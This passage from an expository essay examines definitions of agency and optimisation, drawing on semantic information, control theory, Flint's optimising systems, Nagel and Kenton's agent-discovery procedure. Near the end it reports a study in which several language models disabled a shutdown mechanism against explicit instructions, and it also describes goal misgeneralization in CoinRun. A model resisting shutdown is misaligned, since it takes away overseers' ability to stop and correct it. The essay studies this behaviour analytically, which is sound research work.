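4. Compare the system's viability, a measure of how far it still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of its state, since a living thing can be in only a tiny fraction of the states its matter could take.

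The drop in viability is the value of the information. It is close to zero over a year for rocks lying in fields, because rocks moved to one another's fields last just as long. It is also low over an hour for hurricanes, provided the new surroundings still have warm sea and cool air. It is high over a year for birds that have hidden food in a forest, because a bird in a forest that doesn't match its memories cannot find its food and is more likely to starve.

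Partial scrambling identifies which information matters. In one of their models, food lies at one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing where the food is. It walks towards the food and eats once it is within one place of it. The agent has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But if the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so confusing those three places does it no harm. It only needs to distinguish between place 1, place 5 and the middle three, which takes 1.37 bits. In a variant, the agent walks away from the food, and its information has negative value because the agent would live longer without it.

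*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback et al., 2023) applies the test to a more realistic forager, which moves across a plane at constant speed, burns fuel, detects food within a radius R and collects any food within a smaller radius r. The researchers added noise to the direction its sensor gave and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. With a little noise, the forager lived almost as long as it did without noise, because it still passed close enough to the food to collect it. Its lifetime dropped sharply once the error was large enough to make it miss. The threshold for this drop depends only on r/R. If the collection radius is half the detection radius, the forager needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about the food's direction, and more precision barely extends its lifetime.

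Even the blind forager can live a long time. Its expected lifetime is the time its initial fuel would last, divided by 1 − v/v*, where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which it would run into enough food by chance to live forever. At 90% of v*, it lives on average ten times as long as its initial fuel would last. Plentiful food makes sensing unnecessary for the forager, as the reset action does for the one-bit controller.

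The scrambling test handles the earlier cases well. The clocks, the rock and the oak with its carved letter last just as long if we pair them with the wrong surroundings. So does the bicycle spring, which passed both simpler causal tests. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose semantic information as a measure of autonomous agency, so on their account a system with more of it is more of an agent.

But persistence is too narrow a standard for optimisers in general. If we scramble the link between a chess program's input and the real board, it loses its games but keeps running. A thermostat with a scrambled reading leaves the house freezing but is unharmed. The test wrongly excludes both, or at least excludes the thermostat for the wrong reason. We could replace viability with the good set K and measure how much less often the joint state is in K after scrambling. This admits the chess program, but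 someone must then specify its good states. Sowinski and colleagues see it as an advantage that viability comes from the system's own dynamics rather than an assigned goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously let the scientist choose the viability function, though they think it may be possible to derive one objectively.

The result also depends on the starting distribution. Suppose it contains equal numbers of hurricanes over warm sea and patches of calm air over land, and that viability is the chance of being a hurricane a few days later. Scrambling puts half the hurricanes over land, where they die out, while calm air over the sea mostly stays calm. Because viability falls, the hurricanes seem to have valuable information about where they are. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this result by swapping hurricanes only among places that suit them. They acknowledge that the outcome depends on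 the distribution, the timescale and the boundary, and propose choosing those that maximize semantic information. That could work as a way to search for agents, but it also makes hurricanes most likely to count as agents.

### Tracing an action to its causes

Scrambling measures the value of information to a system over its whole run. It cannot distinguish an action that the environment triggered directly from one that came from the system's memory. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this difference in *When is an action caused from within?*, using simulated agents small enough to analyse completely.

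Each agent, or "animat", has a brain of at most eight binary nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes in between. It sits at the bottom of a grid of 35 by 16 squares and moves left or right while a block falls diagonally towards it. It must catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. A sensor is on only while a block is directly above it, so the animat needs some memory to work out which way a block is moving. Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

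- In the baseline condition, animats had two sensors and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.
- In the one-sensor condition, they had the same task with one sensor.
- In the hard condition, they had two sensors and had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3.

For every action, Juel and colleagues looked for the earlier node states that the motors' state most strongly implies. The strength of a cause, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more probable those earlier states are, given the motors' state, than they would be with the connection cut. In one step, for example, a motor was off because one sensor and one hidden node had both been on, with a strength of 1.415 bits, or a factor of about 2.7. A node that is off can also be a cause, and the same movement can have different causes at different times. The researchers then looked for the causes of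 those causes, going back up to 15 steps or until only sensors were left.

At least 80% of trials succeeded in 49 of the 50 baseline runs and 48 of the hard runs, but in only 11 of the one-sensor runs, so the main comparisons use those 11 one-sensor runs. Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the immediate causes in one-sensor animats than in baseline ones. In the hard condition, the immediate causes involved more nodes than in the baseline, but the share of hidden nodes was similar. When Juel and colleagues traced the causes further back, they found longer and more varied causal chains in both the hard and one-sensor conditions. Only the one-sensor animats had a larger share of hidden nodes in these chains than the baseline animats.

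A high internal share is therefore a poor measure of agency by itself. It seems to reflect how much an animat must use memory to compensate for poor senses, since the hard-task animats distinguished more kinds of block without a high internal share. A clock-driven motor's movements would have entirely internal causes, while the bicycle spring's movements have almost entirely external ones. The length and variety of the causal chains look more informative, because they increased in both conditions that required more memory. But the method requires knowing the system's complete wiring, and it relies on the disputed assumption that the causes of an action's causes are also causes of the action.

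Juel and colleagues also took the animat's boundary as given. They suggest a stricter definition of an agent, which requires that it maintain its own causal borders and that some of its actions originate within them. If there were a reliable way to find such borders in larger systems, the first condition would settle the question of the pursuer's body without leaving it to an observer.

### Planners that look once

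A requirement to sense seems to exclude some competent planners. A robot might photograph a maze, work out a route and then drive it with the camera off. If we move a wall into its path during the drive, the robot continues as planned and crashes. It fails the sensing requirement if we test it during the drive, even though it has already solved the maze.

We can answer this by including the photograph in the period we test. Changing the maze before the robot takes the picture changes its route, so the robot passes. This also distinguishes it from a second robot that makes identical moves because an engineer did the sensing for it, by measuring the maze and installing the route at the factory.

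Over a longer period, however, the rock meets the criterion again, because the first wave determined where it went. Like the robot, the rock was affected by its environment once and then lost contact with it. But the rock has no effect on the waves, whereas the robot's memory determines which part of the maze it drives into. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish stored semantic information, which a system has at the start, from observed semantic information, which it acquires later. After the photograph, the robot has only the stored kind. Scrambling also distinguishes the robot from the rock. If we exchange the robot's memory with that of a robot in a different maze, both crash, but exchanging rocks between beaches has no relevant effect on either rock. The test for stored information, with success in place of survival, therefore includes the robot and excludes the rock.

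Feedback structure makes the problem more acute, because it insulates the controller from its environment while regulation is perfect. On the ring, a sensing requirement is still consistent with feedback structure. Moving the target off the pursuer's square takes the joint state out of the good set. Feedback structure no longer applies outside that set, and the pursuer responds to the move by waiting.

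The two conditions conflict when the good set allows some error, as in the noisy regulator that Baltieri and colleagues described. The controlled logistic map shows that they can also conflict without noise. With a sensor of limited precision, two positions that give the same reading now can move apart and give different readings one step later. The controller's next state then depends on more than its present state, so feedback structure fails even though regulation succeeds. No blind controller could hold the map near its target, so a criterion of agency has to give up feedback structure in this case.

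## Returning to a target after a disturbance

The original pursuer on the ring returns to the target's square if someone knocks it off, while the pursuer that always moves does not. One way to capture this difference is to define optimisation as returning to a target after a disturbance.

### Optimising systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to end up in a certain set of states, the target configuration set, when it starts anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. The system still heads for the same target set after a perturbation, which is a change from outside while the process is under way.

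In the joint system, let T be the target set and B the basin, where T is a small part of B. For every x in B, αⁿ(x) is in T from some n onwards. For the original pursuer, B contains all 25 joint states and T the five in which pursuer and target share a square. The pursuer that always moves fails this criterion because no state outside those five leads into them, so there is no basin beyond the target set. The two clocks and the rock fail for the same reason.

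In a deterministic system, the condition about perturbations adds nothing to the other two. If a perturbation leaves the state inside the basin B, the system still reaches T by the definition of B, which guarantees nothing about states outside it. The important property is how far the basin extends and in which directions, which Flint calls robustness.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves x slightly down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is zero at the square root. If someone overwrites x while the program runs, the next steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

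The program recovers only from a limited range of values, although Flint describes it as recovering from any number the computer can represent. With the step size in Flint's code, the program returns to 1.414 if its guess is overwritten with a number between 0 and 15. A value of −1 leads to −1.414, and a value of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. From 30, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guesses grow without limit.

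Builders working on a house form an optimising system with their materials, because they replace any walls that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint intends the category to be wider than agency. It includes trees, because a tree cut down to the base of its trunk can sprout and grow to full size again. Yet no part of the tree does the optimising while the rest undergoes it, and Flint doesn't count the tree as a goal-directed agent.

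Flint's definition requires the target set to be small, which presupposes a coarse-graining. Flint considers physically closed systems, and in classical mechanics a closed system preserves the volume of any set of exact states, which include velocities as well as positions, so it can't squeeze a large set into a smaller one. A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley only because friction turns its motion into slight movements of countless molecules, which can happen in a huge number of ways. The target set is small if we describe the ball's position and ignore the heat.

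### Directive correlation, plasticity and persistence

Flint's definition has predecessors in the philosophy of biology. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directedness as a relation he called directive correlation. It holds between a response R and a circumstance E, with respect to a later outcome G, if there is an earlier condition C such that:

- changing C, within some range, changes both R and E;
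- each pair of R and E that results from the same value of C leads to G;
- mismatched pairs do not lead to G.

For example, an archer's aim and the place where the arrow must land both depend on where the target stands before the shot. If someone moves the target before the archer aims, both change and the arrow still hits, but it misses if the archer aims for one position while the target is in another.

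Directive correlation differs from Flint's criterion in when the disturbance comes. Sommerhoff varies the conditions before the response, so the archer passes even though she can't correct the arrow in flight. The common cause that makes her success more than luck also admits merely correlated systems, such as two clocks set by the same time signal. The signal determines both readings, and whether those readings match determines whether the clocks agree an hour later.

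Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, developed the idea further in his Dewey Lectures of 1977. As Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains, Nagel treated goal-directedness as a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised, whether or not it has intentions. He required two features:

- Plasticity: the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes.
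- Persistence: the system keeps heading for the goal despite disturbances, because it makes compensating changes.

Plasticity roughly matches Flint's basin of attraction, and persistence matches recovery from perturbations. Persistence requires slightly more than Flint does, since some change inside the system has to offset the disturbance. Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. If it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more.

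### When the plant itself changes

So far the disturbances have changed a system's state and left its workings alone. But a heater may lose power with age, or a house may lose heat faster after somebody removes the insulation. Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one, and

dx/dt = −ax + u + d.

Here a is the rate at which the difference shrinks on its own, u is the controller's action, and d is a constant disturbance, such as heat from a machine. The target is x = 0. With a = 1 and d = 1, the room settles at x = 1 if the controller does nothing.

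A controller given the value of d can cancel it exactly by setting u = −1. If the actuator, the device that carries out the action, is 10% too weak, the actuator delivers only −0.9. Then dx/dt = −x + 0.1, and the temperature settles 0.1 too high.

A proportional controller instead acts in proportion to the error. With a gain of 9, u = −9x and dx/dt = −10x + 1, so the error again settles at 0.1. A higher gain would reduce the error but never remove it, because this controller acts only while there is an error.

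An integral controller uses the integrator from Wonham's example. Let dz/dt = x and u = −z. The system can come to rest only if z stops changing, which requires x = 0. At that point z = 1, and the action exactly cancels the disturbance. To check that the system does come to rest, differentiate the equation for x. For a constant d this gives

d²x/dt² + a dx/dt + x = 0,

the equation of a damped spring, whose motion dies away for every positive a. A weaker actuator replaces the last x with 0.9x, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The controller ends up with z = 1.11, and the weak actuator turns this into the required 1.

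| Controller | Error with a = 1, d = 1 | Actuator 10% too weak | Disturbance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cancellation | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Proportional, gain 9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Integral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Francis and Wonham required this kind of robustness in the linear version of the Internal Model Principle. Under their condition, structural stability, regulation must survive small but otherwise arbitrary changes in the plant. The condition doesn't cover changes to the controller, which has to work as designed.

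The abstract version of the principle dropped structural stability, so a controller that always sets u = −1 can satisfy it. If the good set contains only the state in which x = 0 and d = 1, there are no two states to compare, so feedback structure and detectability both hold. Weakening the actuator shows that this controller succeeds only because its setting happens to suit one plant. Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that some condition like structural stability is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything.

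### Why an integrator is a model

A constant disturbance obeys dd/dt = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same equation, dz/dt = 0. Each value of d also has its own resting value of z, so the integrator can stand in for any constant disturbance.

The integrator does not model other kinds of disturbance. If d = sin t and a = 1, the solution under integral control is x = sin t, an error as large as the disturbance. With no controller, the error would have an amplitude of only 0.71. To remove the error, the controller needs a part that can itself oscillate at the disturbance's frequency.

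Sontag gives a short argument for linear systems that shows where the model comes from. Let s stand for taking a rate of change and 1/s for adding up over time. The room under integral control then satisfies

(s² + s + 1)x = sd.

The single s on the right means that the room responds only to changes in the disturbance. Since s² + s + 1 = s(s + 1) + 1, dividing both sides by s gives

(s + 1)x = d − x/s.

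The last term is the accumulated error, so someone who knew only how the temperature responds to disturbances could work out that the system behaves as if it contained an integrator. In general, a linear system that removes all error caused by a class of lasting disturbances must have a factor on the right that cancels those disturbances. The same division turns this factor into a model of the disturbances inside a feedback loop.

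Sontag's main theorem covers many nonlinear systems and doesn't require a division into plant and controller. It assumes signal detection instead of structural stability, so a sudden change in the input must show up in the output. More precisely, some rate of change of the output must depend on the present input in every state. The theorem also needs technical assumptions about the system's equations, and the disturbance must come from a source that keeps returning close to its earlier states. If the output always settles back to zero despite the disturbance, the system contains a part that receives only the output and can generate every disturbance in the class.

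Signal detection suits biology better than engineering because an organism often needs to detect a change before returning to normal, whereas an ideal cruise control would hold a car's speed so steady that the passengers never noticed a hill. The standard example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food by alternating straight runs with tumbles that turn it in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical rises. If the concentration then stays high, the tumbling soon returns to its usual rate, which leaves the bacterium ready to detect the next change.

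In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues attributed this recovery to integral feedback in the signalling pathway. The model that Sontag analyses tracks bound and unbound receptors. Let B be their total concentration, A their present activity and A₀ the normal activity. The equations of the model imply

dB/dt = A₀ − A.

The total concentration therefore adds up the error in activity, just as z adds up the error in temperature, and it stops changing only when activity is back to normal. Structural stability in Francis and Wonham's sense would be hard to check here. This would require the bacterium to adapt perfectly even if the outside chemical acted on the motors by arbitrary direct routes.

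So the bacterium passes a demanding version of the test, but the target is a level of activity inside the cell. Holding that level steady helps the bacterium find food, but is not the same as finding food. The room passes a weaker version even without a controller. With d = 1 and u = 0, it returns to x = 1 after any push, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl.

### Balls, bowls and pendulums

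By Flint's definition, a ball in a valley is an optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and returns there after a push. Flint accepts this result and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope that would stop the ball under gravity alone. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions of optimisation include any system with an attractor, a set of states that draws in nearby ones, although people usually want the word to mean something more impressive.

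Nagel wanted to exclude a marble in a bowl from the class of goal-directed systems altogether. Following Sommerhoff, he required that the variables governing a goal-directed system be able to vary independently, a condition called orthogonality. The marble fails this condition because its distance from the bottom determines the force pulling it back. A steam engine with a Watt governor, a device that regulates the steam, meets it because physics alone doesn't link the engine's speed to the spread of the governor's arms. They are linked only because somebody has connected the governor to the engine.

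Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that no version of this requirement works. Requiring at least two independent variables excludes the marble but admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum but admits one with a steel bob above a magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood, because each responds to the amount of water separately.

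Requiring instead that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring ones would exclude most genuine cases, because a working system makes the two balance. Nagel therefore made an exception for a balance that the system brings about and would lose if taken apart, as a steam engine would without its governor. Bedau replies that a marble also stops returning to the bottom of its bowl if somebody smashes the bowl. He concludes that any account of goals that makes no reference to value is bound to fail.

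Structural stability offers another way to distinguish the ball from the robot. Suppose the target is a fixed point on the floor, directly below the bottom of the bowl. If we tilt the bowl, the ball settles somewhere else, as the room's temperature does when d changes. A robot with the same target would push the ball back. However, this test works only if we describe the target without referring to the bowl. If the target is "the lowest point of the bowl, wherever that is", the ball reaches it however we tilt the bowl, so the ball passes the test too.

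### Bottle caps, black holes and falling rocks

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan considers a different kind of definition, under which a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be without the system. This seems wrong because it implies that a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, and that a person's liver optimises for their bank balance, since without a liver they would soon earn nothing.

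Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the target set must be smaller than the basin, and here both contain the states in which the water is inside the bottle. A drop outside the bottle also has no tendency to return. On the liver, Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there may be no answer to which part does the optimising. This avoids calling the liver an optimiser of money, but a criterion of agency has to apply to particular parts of the world, and Flint declines to apply it here. Filan would prefer a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that he could recognise an optimiser from its program without running it, since running it might be dangerous.

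A black hole is a harder case than the bottle cap because it draws in matter from a large region. A body falling towards it still falls in after a small push. If we measure the target set by volume, a black hole easily passes Flint's test. But physicists assign a black hole more entropy than the matter that formed it, which suggests that it has more possible exact states than the matter had. If we count exact states instead, the target set isn't small and the black hole fails. Flint excludes the universe as a whole for a similar reason, because the disordered states it is moving towards make up nearly all of its possible states. But counting exact states also excludes the ball, which harms the test more than excluding the black hole helps it.

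Babcock and McShea avoid the difficulty in *Agency as Internal Control* by separating goal-directedness from agency. They use Nagel's two features and accept that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. It reaches the bottom from different starting points, guided from outside by gravity. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from a dung pile is also goal-directed and guided from outside, since it uses polarised light from the sky to keep to a straight line. Beetles lost their way when experimenters fitted them with small shields that hid the sky.

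On this account, something is an agent if it is guided from within. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is not acting as an agent, but one who swims out to escape noisy children is, because her own wants direct her. An *E. coli* bacterium has some agency because it controls its flagellum, the tail that drives it, while a rock has none because it controls no part of itself. Agency comes in degrees, depending on how many layers of structure inside a system guide the layers below them.

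This handles the rock well, but it depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we count the rock and the Earth as one system, the gravity that guides the rock is inside that system. Babcock and McShea need some reason not to draw the boundary there, and recovery from disturbances doesn't supply one. Nagel himself left open whether the difference between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. In a passage that *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes, he recalls that before Newton people regarded falling bodies as goal-directed because they thought each body had a natural place.

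### Optimisers that do not recover

A test of recovery from disturbance can also wrongly exclude systems that do optimise. A robot that moves a ball can overcome many obstacles, but changing a single bit in its memory may stop it permanently. Flint observes that adding the robot to a valley with a ball creates many new ways for a microscopic change to ruin the outcome, while almost no microscopic change would keep the ball from rolling downhill by itself. If every possible perturbation counted equally, the ball alone might be more robust than the ball with the robot.

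The remedy in control theory is to perturb only the plant, so that a flipped bit in the controller doesn't count against the system. But this requires separating the controller from its environment, which Flint wanted to avoid and which can't be done for a tree. Flint also points out that a small change in the robot's memory can give it a new target that it pursues just as effectively. No microscopic change will make a ball roll reliably to a different spot.

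Some programs cannot recover from interference. To find the largest value of 6x − x², a program can set the slope 6 − 2x equal to zero and solve for x, which gives 3. If someone changes the 3 to 10 before the program prints it, the program prints 10. Gradient ascent would have brought the number back to 3. The direct solution is arguably the better method, but only gradient ascent meets this criterion. The archer also fails it once she has released the arrow, because she can no longer correct its path.

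One could test these cases by changing the problem before the system starts, as directive correlation does. If the expression is 8x − x², the direct method correctly gives 4. If the target is further left, the archer aims further left. Both pass this test, but it measures how well a system adapts to its starting conditions, and the clocks set by a common signal also pass.

Definitions that compare the outcome with what would happen without the system also wrongly exclude some cases. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of free will, in which a person does something by choice but would have done it anyway. Similarly, if a thermostat has a backup that takes over when it fails, removing the thermostat doesn't change the temperature, even though the thermostat was controlling it.

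A person trying to become as rich as possible has no final set of states at which they would stop. Flint notes this problem in discussing the liver and allows a continuous scale of better and worse outcomes in place of a fixed target. This extension is sensible but makes recovery harder to define. After a loss, the person may get back to their old balance and still have less than they would have had without the loss.

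### Finding the target by moving it

Disturbances can also show which of several targets a system is pursuing. A well-known example in machine learning comes from CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the network still handled the obstacles well, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

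During training, reaching the coin meant reaching the end of the level, so a perfect record couldn't show which was the network's target. When the coin was moved, the network looked like an optimising system with respect to the end of the level but not the coin. The network was small and had learned only one game, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest as evidence about AI systems, but its method applies more widely.

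*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes an experiment that used an obstacle instead of a moved target. Language models worked on a series of simple tasks and were warned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In some conditions this happened in up to 97% of runs.

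This looks like persistence, but the rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instructions, and the tendency disappeared after some fairly small changes to the prompt. The target is also uncertain. When a model disables the mechanism, its target might be completing the tasks or keeping the computer on, and in this experiment the two go together, as the coin and the end of the level did in training. A task that the model could complete only by letting the computer shut down would separate them.

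## Adapting when actions have different effects

Moving the coin in CoinRun did not change the controls, so a command that moved the character right in training still moved it right in the test. A different kind of experiment changes what a system's actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

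They reason that an agent chooses its actions for the effects it expects them to have. A firm sets its price based on how customers respond, so it would set a different price if it knew they responded differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

The original pursuer on the ring recovers from any knock, but it fails this test. Suppose we rewire it so that the command to move forward moves it one square back. Its rule doesn't change, so it still waits for the target and gives the command when the two share a square. It now meets the target only once every four steps.

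### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The mouse makes a decision D to go left or right. Because of ice, its position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

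If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Its best choice depends on both p and q:

| p (mouse goes where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

To represent the mouse's response to such changes, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, which we call π.

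The difference between the two kinds of variable is clearest if the mouse plays many times and learns only from earlier rounds. Changing a mechanism means changing the ice or the cheese in every round, then observing the mouse once its behaviour has settled. Changing an ordinary variable means, for example, pushing the mouse left in a single round, which gives it no chance to adapt. The discovery procedure then has four steps:

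1. Find the causal links. Hold every variable fixed except two, vary one of them, and see whether the other changes. Here π changes with p and with q.
2. Check whether each of these links remains when the variable whose mechanism we varied no longer affects anything. Nothing depends on U, so the link from q to π remains. X does affect something, so we make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, and the link from p to π disappears.
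3. Check whether the remaining link disappears when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If the mouse slides at random whatever it chooses, moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule, so the link from q to π disappears.
4. A link that remains in step 2 and disappears in step 3 joins a utility to a decision. U is therefore a utility, D is a decision, and X matters to the mouse only as a means to the cheese.

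Step 3 separates adapting for the sake of an effect from merely changing when the surroundings change. A metal bar grows longer in a warm room, but it would do so even if its length affected nothing.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent makes the best available choice whatever the mechanisms are, and that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way steps 2 and 3 test for. The second rules out false positives by assumption, so the theorem can't show that non-agents fail the test. Without it, the procedure still finds a decision if the experimenter includes a variable that matters to the agent and makes a change that alters the agent's best choice. An experimenter who reversed the ice and the cheese together would see no adaptation, because the best choice would stay the same.

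The choice of variables also affects the answer. If we leave U out of the model, the procedure labels X as the utility, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right for its own sake. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more serious objection that we can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. In the discussion under *discovering agents*, the forum post announcing the paper, a coauthor replied that repeated rounds offer a natural way to distinguish mechanism variables from other variables. This works for the mouse but depends on a clear division between rounds.

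### A heater that cools

Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and someone rewires the heater so that it cools. The thermostat then leaves the heater on while the room keeps getting colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from their makers.

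A commenter on the post asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. He suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without anyone redesigning them or evolution reshaping them. Humans would qualify, but ants probably would not.

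If the test includes the process that created a device, it is too easy to pass. A bottle cap would pass because its designer would have made it wider for a wider bottle. Every artefact passes in this way, so the test doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a bottle cap. It is more informative to test the device alone, over a stated period, and to treat its origin as a separate question.

Better engineering does not necessarily help. The integral controller removed the error in the room's temperature even when its actuator was too weak. Take the same room, dx/dt = −ax + u + d, with a = 1 and an integral gain of 2, so that dz/dt = x and u = −2z. Now reverse the actuator, so that the room receives 2z instead of −2z. Differentiating the equation for x gives

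d²x/dt² + dx/dt − 2x = 0.

Solutions of the form eʳᵗ require r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, so r is 1 or −2, and the error grows like eᵗ. If the disturbance is d = 1 and both x and z start at zero, then x = (eᵗ − e⁻²ᵗ)/3. The error is about 49 at t = 5, whereas without any controller it would never exceed 1. The error grows exponentially for every positive gain g, because r² + r − g = 0 always has a positive solution.

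The controller's rule, u = −2z, works with an actuator of any strength as long as it pushes in the right direction, so the rule does not have to change when the actuator is weak.

### Learning the sign of the actuator

For years, control theorists did not know whether a controller could work without information about which way its input moves the system's output. As *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts, Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every system in a standard linear class without this information. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in 1983.

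The simplest case leaves out the disturbance and the room's own tendency to return to normal. The plant is dx/dt = bu, where b is 1 or −1 and the controller doesn't know which. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) gives Nussbaum's control law in this form:

u = N(k)x, dk/dt = x², with N(k) = k² cos k.

The variable k adds up the squared error, so it never decreases. As k grows, the gain N(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller pushes one way, then the other, harder each time.

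To see why this works, differentiate x². The result is 2x · bN(k)x, which equals 2bN(k) dk/dt. Adding up over time gives

x(t)² = x(0)² + 2b ∫ N(s) ds, with the integral running from k(0) to k(t).

The integral reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k increases. If k grew without limit, the right-hand side would eventually become negative, whatever the sign of b. But the left-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so k must stay bounded. Since k accumulates the squared error, the error must decay to zero.

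The error can grow before the controller brings it to zero. Suppose x starts at 1 and k at 0. If b = 1, the controller first pushes the wrong way, and the error rises to 1.39 before it falls to zero. The gain settles at about −3.3. If b = −1, the first push is in the right direction and the error drops to 0.26. But k is still growing, so the gain changes sign too soon, and the error climbs to 6.4 before the controller brings it to zero with a gain of about 34.

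The controller can also cope with a later reversal. If it has settled with b = 1 and someone then reverses the actuator, even a tiny push makes the error climb to about 6.3 before it falls back to zero. But the guarantee holds only for plants of the assumed kind. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* notes that fast dynamics missing from the model can make this controller fail.

If we count the gain as the policy, Nussbaum's controller passes the main test, because its final policy depends on what its actions do. However, it seems to fail step 3. If we disconnect the actuator and hold the error at 1, k keeps growing and the gain swings more and more widely. If we hold the error at 0, the gain stays where it is. The controller changes its policy in response to its surroundings even when no policy would make any difference.

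The full procedure, read strictly, therefore excludes Nussbaum's controller. That reading may be too strict, since many real learners would fail for the same reason. For example, a mouse that slides at random could easily settle on whichever choice happened to come before its last piece of cheese. Relaxing step 3 to admit such a mouse would also admit Nussbaum's controller. We would then be accepting agents of a very limited kind, since the controller adapts to one unknown and makes no use of what it learned from an earlier reversal.

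### Frozen weights

A trained neural network acts according to its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Kenton and colleagues consider a policy learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to obtain more reward. They hold that a policy with fixed weights is in general not an agent, because it will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. They do count the training process as an agent, because training in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

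Training, however, adapts only to certain changes. If someone reverses a game's controls, further training can teach the network to press the opposite buttons. But if someone reverses the sign of the weight updates, each update tends to make the network worse, and ordinary training cannot correct this. Experimenters who conclude that a system is an agent should therefore state which effects they changed.

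A language model with frozen weights can also change its behaviour during a task, because its output depends on the text it has received and produced so far. Evidence on how well models adapt this way is mixed and has changed quickly. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested language models on a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changed several times without notice. All the models were much less accurate than humans, and their errors did not decline as they gained experience with a new rule.

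More recent models do better. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models decision problems with hidden rules, in areas such as finance and healthcare. The model sees a case described by several numbers and picks one of four actions, from the weakest intervention to the strongest. It can also try cases of its own to learn which actions work well. Partway through, the researchers replace one of the relevant factors with another and reverse the effect of a second factor, without telling the model.

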